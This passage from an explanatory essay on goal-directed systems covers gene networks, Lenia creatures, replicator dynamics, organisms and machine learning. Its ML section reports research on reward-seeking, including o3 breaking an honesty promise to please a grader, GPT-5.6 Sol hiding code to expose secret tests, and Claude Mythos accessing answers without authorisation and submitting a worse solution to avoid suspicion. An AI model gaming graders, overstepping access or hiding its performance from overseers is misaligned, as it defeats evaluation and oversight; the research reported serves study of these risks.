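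The finding that the networks can reach many end states also depends on how Etcheverry and colleagues chose them. They dropped systems that often failed to settle or that oscillated, and those whose trial runs ended in only a few places. They compared the rest with 300 random networks of similar size and connectivity. None of the random networks had enough end states to pass the same filter, and even the most varied scored below 0.026 on the study's measure of spread. The biological networks averaged from 0.117 for plants to 0.238 for humans. But the filter had already removed the biological networks with few end states, and the random ones all used one type of equation that limits how many end states are possible. Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and call for a broader comparison.

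To picture a network's behaviour, the researchers drew a landscape in which the height of each state is −ln P, where P is the proportion of simulated runs that pass through it. The objective, ln P, is therefore high in the valleys. The free energy principle uses the same formula, but here P comes from runs that the researchers chose. When they switched from randomly chosen runs to runs from the curiosity search, a wide new valley appeared, even though the network's equations had not changed.

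A network can also return reliably to a state that is bad for the animal it belongs to. One of the models describes how the protein RKIP affects ERK, a protein that carries signals inside cells. Six of the model's ten most robust trajectories ended with high ERK and low RKIP, a combination often linked to tumours. Etcheverry and colleagues looked for a treatment by trying random schedules that reset the level of a third molecule every 10 seconds for 100 seconds. One schedule moved all six end states back towards the healthy region and still worked when they added noise, pushes and walls. The schedule did not change the network's connections, so it had moved the system from one basin to another.

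These results come from simulations of isolated networks, and some of the end states may be artifacts of the equations that no real cell would show. Even if all the end states are real, each network has many attractors, and the results give no reason to call one of them *the* goal. Bedau would say that the tumour state is not a goal, because it benefits nobody, but the recovery reading does not exclude states for that reason.

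### Simulated organisms

The creatures in Lenia are closer to whole organisms, since each has a body that moves and can die. At each step, every cell on the grid takes a weighted average of the cells around it, and a growth function turns that average into a rise or fall in the cell's value. Cool and colleagues made parts of the grid invisible. A cell near an invisible region leaves it out of the average, rather than counting it as zeros, and gives more weight to the cells it can still detect.

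Cool and colleagues judged whether a creature had survived by listing the values of its active cells from highest to lowest and measuring the average difference between this list and a typical one, based on 5,400 snapshots of undisturbed creatures. The negative of this difference can serve as the objective function U. The target set contains every list at least as close to the typical one as the most unusual snapshot was. The score doesn't depend on where the cells are, so an intact creature would still count as healthy if its cells were scrambled. In practice, the score separated intact creatures from blank grids, runaway growth and changes into some other pattern.

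They put four kinds of creature in the middle of ten environments containing invisible regions and ran 2,000-step simulations with each creature starting in 360 different orientations. Three of the four tended to turn away from the regions, though nobody had designed them to, while the fourth, S1s, died on contact. The Orbium was the best at turning away. It travels in a straight line until the areas its cells average over begin to overlap a region. If the region is on its right, it turns left, and it turns more sharply as it gets nearer. K4s often skirts the edge of a region, or collapses into a pulsating shape and re-emerges travelling the other way. K6s mostly slides along the edges.

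Cool and colleagues call this avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, but their explanation doesn't rely on fear. It starts from the fact that a creature recovering from a disturbance regains its form but not always its heading, which they call *partial equifinality*. The chemical network that restored the ratio of a to b, but not their total, showed a similar partial recovery.

Whether a disturbance changes a creature's heading seems to depend on how close it pushes the creature to the edge of its basin. Cool and colleagues tested this by placing an invisible patch, three cells by three, at every point on each creature's body in turn. After some patches, the creature quickly regained its form and kept nearly the same heading. Others killed it by pushing it out of the basin. The patches that caused sharp turns lay next to the lethal ones, and they left the creature badly distorted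 and slow to recover. No creature made a large turn after a quick and easy recovery, although many slow recoveries involved hardly any turn.

This fits the differences between the four. In the Orbium, the places that cause turning lie in front of the lethal core, so they touch a patch first and the Orbium has time to change course. In S1s, the lethal places run along most of the front edge. K6s has no lethal places for patches of this size, and it turns only weakly.

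The account explains why a creature near the edge of its basin might change heading, but not why it turns away from the invisible region. A creature with the same sort of basin could turn towards that region and die. Cool and colleagues accept that the direction of the turn is a feature of each creature that "could have been otherwise", and they can't yet predict from Lenia's rules which creatures will show avoidance. They also inferred how near a creature was to the edge of its basin from the positions of the lethal patches, because mapping the edge would take too much computation. They tested only four creatures, with one kind of disturbance.

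Like the weather around the heated rooms, an invisible region that stays in place counts as a perturbation only if the state includes it. If the state does include it, and U measures how closely the creature resembles its usual form, the Orbium satisfies the recovery reading over a fairly wide range of surroundings, and S1s over a narrow range. Neither satisfies it if the objective is to keep to a particular heading. Avoiding the dark is therefore better described as something that happens while the creature recovers its form than as a second goal.

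### Natural selection

A population's state can be the share of each type in it. Suppose that type i has Nᵢ members and multiplies at rate fᵢ, its fitness, so that dNᵢ/dt = fᵢNᵢ. Let xᵢ be its share of the population and let

f̄ = Σ xᵢfᵢ

be the average fitness. Dividing Nᵢ by the total and differentiating gives the *replicator equation*,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. If the fitnesses are constant, the average changes only because the shares do:

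df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ dxᵢ/dt = Σ xᵢfᵢ² − f̄² = Var(f).

Average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose that half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2. The average is 1.5, each type is 0.5 away from it, and the variance is 0.25, so average fitness rises at 0.25 per unit of time. When the fitter type makes up 90% of the population, the rate has fallen to 0.09. As *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) points out, selection ends when the fittest type has taken over and no variance remains.

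A variance can't be negative, so average fitness is an objective that never falls in this population. The population also fits the recovery reading. If a disaster kills nearly all members of the fittest type, the survivors' descendants take over again. If it kills every member of that type, the population is outside the basin, because the replicator equation doesn't include mutations that could bring the type back.

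The biologist Ronald Fisher stated a result of this kind in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) remarks that Fisher gave no mathematical justification for it, though it can be proved in the simplest case, where each organism has one copy of each gene and fitnesses are constant. When fitnesses change, there is a second term, as *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) shows:

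df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ xᵢ dfᵢ/dt.

Several later writers have argued that Fisher meant the theorem to cover only the first term. The second term can easily outweigh it. Suppose a share x of a population cooperates and the rest cheat. The cooperators' work gives everyone a fitness of 3x, and cheats get an extra 1 because they do none of it. Cheats are always fitter, so they spread. At x = ½, the variance in fitness adds 0.25 to the rate of change of average fitness, but the loss of cooperators lowers everyone's fitness and contributes −0.75. Average fitness therefore falls at 0.5 per unit of time. If almost everyone cooperates at the start, it falls from nearly 3 to 1 as the cheats take over.

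Selection does still raise something in this population, namely the share of cheats. In other cases it raises nothing. Suppose there are three types that compete as in rock-paper-scissors, and let r, p and s be their shares. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, rock's fitness is s − p, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. The replicator equation gives

dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r).

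One type's gain is another's loss, so average fitness is always 0. The product of the three shares, rps, is also constant, because its proportional growth rate is (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r) = 0. States with the same value of rps form a loop around the even mixture, and the population follows this loop forever. If the population starts with 60% rock and 20% each of paper and scissors, paper rises to 60%, then scissors, then rock again.

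As on any cycle, an objective that the population never lowers must stay constant round the loop. Pushing the population to a different mixture puts it on a different loop, so it also fails the recovery reading. Selection favours whichever types are doing best at each moment, but the population doesn't move towards any end state.

Larger contests can behave the same way. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, studied all games in which gains and losses cancel. If some mixture of all the types leaves them all doing equally well, almost every trajectory keeps returning close to its start, so no continuous objective can keep rising. If no such mixture exists, some types die out, so the population does have a direction.

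Most competition falls between these cases and the one with constant fitnesses. *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026) splits the table of how types affect one another into two parts, and shows that the part in which one type's gain is another's loss contributes nothing to average fitness. This part can still make the population cycle, and average fitness may rise and fall during the cycle while its average over time stays the same. Whether evolution raises average fitness therefore has to be checked case by case.

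### Does an organism aim at reproduction or at its own upkeep?

Average fitness is a property of a population, so it isn't the objective of any particular animal, even where selection raises it. The obvious candidate for an animal's objective is its own reproduction. Living animals descend from those that reproduced, so they tend to behave in ways that once led to offspring. Busseniers and colleagues accept a version of this view when they call survival and reproduction the implicit goal of evolved systems.

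But this makes an animal's goals depend on its ancestors rather than on how it behaves now. A mule is nearly always sterile, yet it looks for food and keeps warm as reliably as a horse. Its present behaviour shows no tendency towards producing offspring.

The philosophers of biology Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich argued in 2017 that organisms aim to maintain themselves. Their argument is based on *constraints*, which are structures that channel a process, as an enzyme channels a reaction or a vessel channels blood. In an organism, the constraints depend on one another. The heart supplies the liver with blood, and the liver helps keep the heart alive. An organism's activity therefore helps explain why the organism still exists, without appeal to its ancestors or the future. Barandiaran and Rama add that this sets a standard for each part. The heart ought to pump at a certain rate because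 the other organs depend on it to do so, and it can fail to meet that standard.

Barandiaran and Rama themselves raise a problem with treating upkeep as an attractor. Every organism dies and stays dead, so if its goal is the state it ends up in, its goal is to die. The recovery reading partly answers this, because it requires a small target set and nearly all arrangements of an animal's molecules are dead ones. But that depends on describing the animal in molecular detail. If its state is just its body temperature, a corpse cooling to room temperature is approaching a very small target set. And since no animal lives forever, upkeep can be the objective only over a chosen period, such as a normal lifetime.

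Mistakes are also a problem for defining a goal as the end state a system reaches. In a well-known experiment, an adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A, and an infant between 8 and 12 months old finds it there each time. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches, but after a delay of a few seconds the infant often reaches for A. If the goal were the end state, the infant would have been aiming for an empty hiding place. Barandiaran and Rama reject this because infants who search in the wrong place look towards the people around them more than before, which suggests that they expected to find the toy, and because they start searching at B after several failures.

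They conclude that a behaviour has a goal only if success or failure affects what happens next. An animal that succeeds goes on to something else, and one that fails tries again, changes its method or gives up and pursues another goal. A washing machine stuck on the same programme does none of these. The attractors in their account are therefore temporary, since an animal that has drunk enough walks away from the water. The general definition can accommodate this if the state includes thirst as well as position, because U can then be high for an animal that is far from the water but not thirsty. The infant's mistake is harder to accommodate, because to count it as a mistake the describer has to watch many trials or look for evidence of what the infant expected.

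It is also unclear what an organism is supposed to maintain. Barandiaran and Rama think it maintains a network of habits as well as a living body. Each habit strengthens itself through repetition, and together they make up the animal's way of life. But a person's smoking habit also maintains itself, while damaging their lungs. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to a parasite and think that only a whole network of habits sets a standard for behaviour. That doesn't help much if smoking is part of the network, and they leave open how the body's needs shape the standards for habits.

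The strongest evidence against self-maintenance as the goal of living systems comes from animals that sacrifice themselves. A worker bee may die after stinging an intruder. Busseniers and colleagues concede that systems sometimes have goals that conflict with their survival or are unrelated to it. A defender of self-maintenance could say that the bee is maintaining its colony, but then the goal is not to maintain itself.

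The choice of state space decides part of this dispute. Pacific salmon swim back to the stream where they hatched, spawn there and die. If the state covers only the salmon's body and position, an observer can see that the fish is heading for the stream, but no objective can depend on the eggs. If the state includes the eggs, reproduction can be the objective, and the salmon reaches a high value of it by letting its body fail.

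## Do machine-learning systems fit the definition?

Before engineers train a neural network, they choose a *loss function*, which measures how badly the network is doing. The objective U is minus the loss, so it doesn't have to be inferred, as a salmon's would. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights then usually stay fixed while people use the network, so training and the trained network are different systems and need not have the same objective.

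| | Training | A trained language model at work |
|---|---|---|
| State | The weights | The text so far, plus any files the model can change |
| Dynamics rule | Adjust the weights to lower the loss | Use the fixed weights to choose the next piece of text |
| Objective | Minus the loss | Success at a task that somebody names |

A model's weights are the state during training, but afterwards they are part of the dynamics rule, as the weather was in the heated-rooms example. As a language model generates text, it always increases at least one function, the length of that text, so a useful test requires choosing the objective in advance.

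### Going downhill in steps

The basic training method is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single weight x with loss L(x), the rule is

x′ = x − ηL′(x),

where η is the step size. If the loss is x²/2, its slope is x, so x′ = (1 − η)x and each step multiplies the loss by (1 − η)². The loss therefore falls only if η is between 0 and 2.

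| Step size η | Successive values of x | Loss at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Falls by three-quarters |
| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Falls by three-quarters |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Stays the same |
| 2.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | More than doubles |

At a step size of 2.5, the rule still points downhill from every state, but the loss rises at every step because each step overshoots the minimum and ends higher on the other side. The machine that steered by a moving light failed in the same way, swinging wider each time. This can't happen in continuous time, because the rule is then a gradient system.

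With more weights, the most sharply curved direction limits the step size. If the loss is (50x² + y²)/2, the slope in the x direction is 50x, so η must be below 0.04. The loss then never rises, but y, the flatter direction, gets less than 4% closer to the bottom with each step.

Engineers usually estimate the slope from a random sample of the training data, which adds errors. Suppose that for the loss x²/2 the estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The expected loss after a step is then

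((1 − η)²x² + η²)/2.

With η = 0.1, this is below the current loss only if x is more than about 0.23 from the bottom. Closer than that, the errors raise the loss on average by more than following the slope lowers it, so training fails the average reading there, as the draughty room does near 10 degrees. Training passes the recovery reading, because from any start x eventually comes within 1.1 of the bottom and stays there.

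Real training has less reliable basins than this. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a high-dimensional dynamical system that small disturbances to the data, weights or learning signal can push into abrupt and irreversible collapse. A training run may therefore lower its loss for a long time and still be unable to recover from a small disturbance.

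### Two learners that go round in circles

Gradient descent can also fail to improve anything when two learners have opposed objectives. Let one learner control x and try to minimise xy, while another controls y and tries to maximise it. If each follows its own gradient in continuous time,

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x.

The rate of change of x² + y² is −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the pair moves in a circle around (0, 0). The product xy rises and falls with an average of zero, and neither learner makes lasting progress. Either would succeed if the other stayed fixed. If y stayed at 1, for example, x would keep falling and so would xy.

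Each step of size η multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 1 + η², so the pair spirals outwards. An observer could say that the pair raises x² + y², but this is neither learner's objective. Engineers can meet the same difficulty when they train an image generator against a second network that is trained to detect its fakes. As with the populations playing rock-paper-scissors, each part can follow an improving rule while neither part's objective describes the direction of the whole.

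### Training objective and pursued objective

Even when training succeeds, the trained model may pursue something other than the training objective. Training scores a model only on what it does in the training situations, so two policies that act identically there get the same score even if they would act differently elsewhere.

In a well-known example, engineers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both policies earn the same reward. Moving the coin shows which policy the agent learned, just as bringing a room to 19.7 degrees shows whether a thermostat is set to 19.5 or 20.

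A language model could also learn to pursue reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An automated grader often decides the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to detect when the grader is good, because the behaviour that earns reward is then also the behaviour the developers want.

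Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI test whether a model follows its grader or its developers by changing what it believes each of them wants. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and the developers want the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they give both copies the same task and see whose preference each one follows. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate.

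The documents have to include both preferences. In early trials with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned only about the grader's preference could infer that users shared it, and would then look reward-seeking when it was trying to please the users.

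The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
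| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader far more often. The differences are better evidence than the separate percentages, because both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in general and lowered the early version's rate of promise-breaking well below its previous level.

Tests of neutral coding habits, such as the choice of single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or EU law as training went on. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, its behaviour changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

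The method doesn't show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, since both would make it follow the grader. The finding also may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Whether training produces reward-seeking may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model receives and on which tasks.

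### Why a trait spreads during training

A simple model shows how a trait can become more common without anyone intending it. Suppose that training makes each kind of response grow or shrink according to how far its reward is above or below average. This is the replicator equation, with reward in place of fitness. If a share p of responses has some trait, and those responses earn r₁ on average while the rest earn r₀, then

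dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

If half of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn 0.8 while the rest earn 0.6, their share grows at 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 per unit of time. If both kinds earn the same, the share doesn't change, even if the developers strongly prefer one of them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring such pressures. The measurements are meant to give researchers a shared basis for comparing and testing verbal arguments about why traits spread.

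One such argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment, while a habit suited to one environment earns it only there. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to take over, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. More varied training is also the usual remedy for an agent that runs right instead of collecting the coin, so it could correct one unintended objective while encouraging another.

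### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a trained model misses its target, it may miss in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each there is. For a numerical answer a, with average ā over repeated attempts and correct value y,

E[(a − y)²] = (ā − y)² + E[(a − ā)²].

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which comes from consistently missing in one direction, and the second is the variance. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error, so it is 0 if every attempt goes wrong identically and 1 if the attempts are right on average but scattered.

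Suppose somebody measures the temperature in two of the heated rooms at random times, and the correct temperature is 20 degrees. The constantly heated room is always at 30 degrees, so its squared error is 100. All of that error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The room with the thermostat is at either 18.89 or 21.11 degrees, so its squared error is only 1.23, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

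Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's own attitudes to safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula based on the log probabilities a model gives each option.

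Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about equally accurate.

Asking models to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger reasoning budget lets a model correct its mistakes. Averaging the answers from several attempts also helped, as expected. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. But an agent can't use averaging for actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

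The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the models' errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

### Transformers that imitate steepest descent

One of the experiments combines the two systems in this section by training a model whose own task is to lower a function. Hägele and colleagues ran a hand-written steepest-descent program from many random starting points on a bowl-shaped function of several variables, which curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to take the current position as a string of digits and output the program's next step.

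In the test, each transformer ran by itself, taking its own output as the next position, so an error in one step changed the starting point for all later steps. Larger transformers got closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent. Error-incoherence also rose during a run. In the smallest models it levelled off at a lower value because they stopped moving.

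Hägele and colleagues conclude that these models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. The experiment gives only limited support for extending this conclusion to language models in general. Every transformer learned from a program with one correct objective, and no wrong objective fitted the training examples equally well, unlike in the coin game, where running right did. A large, persistent bias would therefore have been surprising.

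The program being copied also doesn't improve its objective at every step. Its steps have a fixed length, so when it is very near the minimum, the next step overshoots and the objective rises. Like the thermostat, it gets close to its goal and then keeps moving around it.

### Are language models optimisers by nature?

Hägele and colleagues say that large language models "are dynamical systems, but not optimizers" before reinforcement learning. A model traces a trajectory through an enormous space of possible texts and actions, and somebody has to train it to act as an optimiser. They argue that this training is difficult because systems that optimise a fixed loss are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that a randomly chosen system has no chance of being one. In a blog post on the work, they add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress often grows exponentially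 with the number of dimensions.

Under the definition used here, an optimiser is a dynamical system that tends to raise a named objective, so a system can be both. The argument is about how rare such systems are. They were similarly rare in the count of rules on ten states, where one rule in 2,756 never lowered a ranking chosen in advance.

But "measure zero" is too strong for the recovery reading. Almost any change to a system's rule will stop it from following the steepest route exactly, but a system that returns to a target set will usually still do so after a small change. If the thermostat's heater adds 4.1 degrees per step instead of 4, the room settles between about 19.1 and 21.4 degrees, still inside the target set of 18 to 22. A range of heater strengths therefore satisfies the recovery reading, and most systems that recover well can be varied in the same way.

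Critics online pointed out that almost every interesting property is equally rare among dynamical systems. Hardly any produce grammatical English, yet language models do because training selects for it. One of the paper's authors agreed and said that this was the point, since every such property takes work to produce. The author thinks the open question is what errors a powerful but imperfect model will still make. That question is reasonable, but rarity among random systems doesn't help answer it, because developers are deliberately training models to complete long tasks.

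### What error-incoherence leaves out

The critics mainly objected that the word "incoherence" suggests a lack of purpose, while the measure concerns only the make-up of the errors. It rates a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer as perfectly coherent, and an excellent model whose few errors are scattered as highly incoherent, like the thermostat. The author accepted the point about the broken model but replied that scattered errors are still safer, because a model that sometimes pursues the wrong goal would at least not pursue the same one every time.

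Variance can also be part of a good strategy. One critic objected that an ideal rock-paper-scissors player would look incoherent, because the best way to play against a skilled opponent is to choose at random.

Bias is also hard to interpret, because it can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. Suppose a model is unsure between two answers and always gives each a probability of one-half. In the multiple-choice version of the measure, all of its error is bias, because its probabilities never vary. Yet the only thing the model does consistently is report its uncertainty. Low error-incoherence is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal.

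Another critic thought the finding about longer reasoning was obvious, because people and machines make more mistakes on harder tasks. The comparison between attempts at the same question addresses much of this objection, since the difficulty doesn't change. But it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong.

Critics also said that the paper had overstated the results on model size, since coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. In response, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to refer to "error incoherence" and to say that the relationship with intelligence is inconsistent. The post now describes the results as one piece of evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The author apologised for the original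 post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper, but stood by the experiments.

### How fully do models use their abilities?

A model can also fall short of a goal without trying as hard as it could. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures this by comparing a model's average result, R, with the result R* that it would get by fully using its abilities and the result R₀ of acting at random:

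GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with an error of about 10% each time. To estimate R*, the researchers first ask the model only to find the height of a single block, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well.

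With five blocks, choosing two at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and choosing the two tallest gives 17.5. A model that measures well enough to reach 17.3 but averages 16.6 gains 1.6 of a possible 2.3 centimetres over random choice, so it scores about 0.7. A model that measures poorly could score 1 with shorter towers by making full use of its measurements, like the mouse that always followed its unreliable nose.

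The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Encouragement in the prompt improved the results of the model they tried it on, but that model still did not fully use its abilities.

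Another task comes closer to testing the recovery reading. The model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they coped with the disturbances about as well as they did when building was their only task. The models ranked fairly similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the model and not just of the particular task.

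A low score still has more than one explanation. The test considers only the goal in the prompt, but developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be trading accuracy against length, as Kalman's controllers balance error against effort. It would then seem to pursue its goal weakly only because the test's objective leaves out effort.

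These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models behave. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* extends this kind of testing by altering the environment in controlled ways and giving the agent tasks with several goals. This can reveal that an agent succeeds only in familiar surroundings, which a score from a single environment would not show.

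Some 2026 models have pursued goals persistently, though not always the goals their testers intended. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal a task's secret tests. They also report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Submitting the worse solution serves an objective that counts the chance of being caught as well as the score, but not one that counts the score alone.

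## Must a goal-directed system represent its goal?

An objective that includes the chance of being caught fits what Claude Mythos did, but an objective can fit a system's behaviour without existing inside the system. The state space, objective function and dynamics rule describe only what a system does. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a system has a goal only if something inside it represents that goal. One reason they give is that animals often pursue things that aren't there.

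### The cat at the empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem in 1959. A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. Most people would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, although no trajectory from its present state ends with it catching one. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal to direct the behaviour, but here there is no mouse to produce them.

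The obvious objective for the cat is the negative of its distance from the mouse, but this is undefined when there is no mouse. An objective of 1 when the cat has caught a mouse and 0 otherwise is always defined, but it stays at 0 however long the cat waits. Scheffler added that crouching doesn't show which goal the cat has, since it might be waiting for a bird.

One reply is that the cat would catch a mouse if one came out. The general definition allows for this, because the dynamics rule covers every state in X, including those that never occur. If the state includes the position of any mouse, the rule leads from most states with a mouse nearby to one in which the cat has caught it. The actual state, with no mouse, is outside the basin.

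Tugby describes cases in which this reply gives the wrong answer. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would go for the salmon and never catch the mouse, even though it is waiting for a mouse now. Adding "unless something interferes" doesn't help much, because nobody could list every possible interference, and if interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes trivial.

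The recovery reading can account for the salmon because it requires a system to reach its goal from a wide range of states, not from every state. A hawk that systematically wounds its prey without killing it is harder to account for. All its hunts end with a wounded animal, so on the recovery reading its goal is to wound, even if it was trying to kill.

Scheffler's own objection was that the cat would also pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared. Its dynamics rule therefore has a second target set, and the reply gives no reason to say that the cat is crouching for a mouse and not for cream. An observer cannot supply a reason by saying that waiting at a mousehole improves the chance of getting a mouse but not of getting cream, because this hole is empty and waiting there improves the chance of getting a mouse only from the cat's point of view.

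The other reply therefore defines the objective on the states that the cat expects. *Values*, an online page on the theory of agents, likewise argues that an agent's values must ultimately apply to its model of the world, which is much simpler than the world and may be wrong. Let V be the cat's estimate of its chance of catching a mouse if it keeps waiting. Suppose V starts at 0.3, a mouse behind the hole would come out in any given hour with probability one-half, and the cat would always catch it. After an hour without a mouse, Bayes' rule lowers V to

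0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.18.

V is defined whether or not there is a mouse. It rises when the cat walks from the sofa to the hole, but falls while the cat waits there. By the cat's estimate, V has a 0.15 chance of rising to 1 and a 0.85 chance of falling to 0.18, so its expected value stays at 0.3 and the cat passes if the definition requires only that V not fall on average. But the hole is empty, so V is actually certain to fall and the cat fails. Whether the cat counts as goal-directed therefore depends on whether the dynamics rule uses the cat's probabilities or the actual ones.

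An objective defined on an agent's model can also lose its meaning when the model changes. For example, a child who wants to stay on Father Christmas's good side has this problem when they learn that Father Christmas doesn't exist.

This reply handles the empty mousehole better, but it is no longer purely behavioural, because something in the cat has to encode the estimate. Tugby objects to making this a general requirement because it is difficult to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have inner representations. A thermostat with a broken heater keeps signalling for heat that never comes, much as the cat keeps waiting, but few people would say the thermostat expects anything.

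### Searching for the best action

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A planning program is an optimiser, and so is a training algorithm, which searches through possible weights. A bottle cap is not, because its designer did the searching. A trained network may or may not be an optimiser.

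A system that optimises can behave exactly like one that follows a simple rule. Suppose a designer replaces a thermostat's rule, "heat when below 20", with a program that predicts the next temperature with the heater on and with it off, then chooses whichever is closer to 20. On a 10-degree day, the predictions from temperature T are 0.8T + 6 with the heater on and 0.8T + 2 with it off. The first is closer to 20 when their midpoint, 0.8T + 4, is below 20, which happens exactly when T is below 20. So if the program leaves the heater off in a tie, it makes the same choices as the simple rule and the room follows the same trajectory, even though only the program is an optimiser.

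If the program also measures the outside temperature, it can do better when the weather changes. On a 5-degree day it turns the heater on below 21.25 degrees and keeps the room between 18 and 22, whereas the simple thermostat keeps it between 17 and 21. But an engineer could get the same improvement without a search by using the rule "heat when below 22.5 minus a quarter of the outside temperature".

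Richard Ngo doubts that a definition of this kind adequately describes goal-directed behaviour. Part of the difficulty is that the meaning of "explicitly represented" is unclear. The thermostat program stores the number 20 in one place in memory, where anybody can find it. A large neural network might spread the scoring over millions of weights that also have other functions. If a goal is explicit when someone can change it without disturbing the rest of the system, then an ordinary thermostat has an explicit goal, the setting on its dial, even though it does no searching. If a goal is explicit whenever an observer could work it out from the mechanism, then the shape of a bowl explicitly represents a goal, namely the bottom.

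Ngo's own account uses six features: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Kenton and colleagues list them in *Discovering Agents* and point out that each is open to interpretation. But because the features come in degrees, they don't require a yes-or-no judgment about what is explicit.

### Acting before the event

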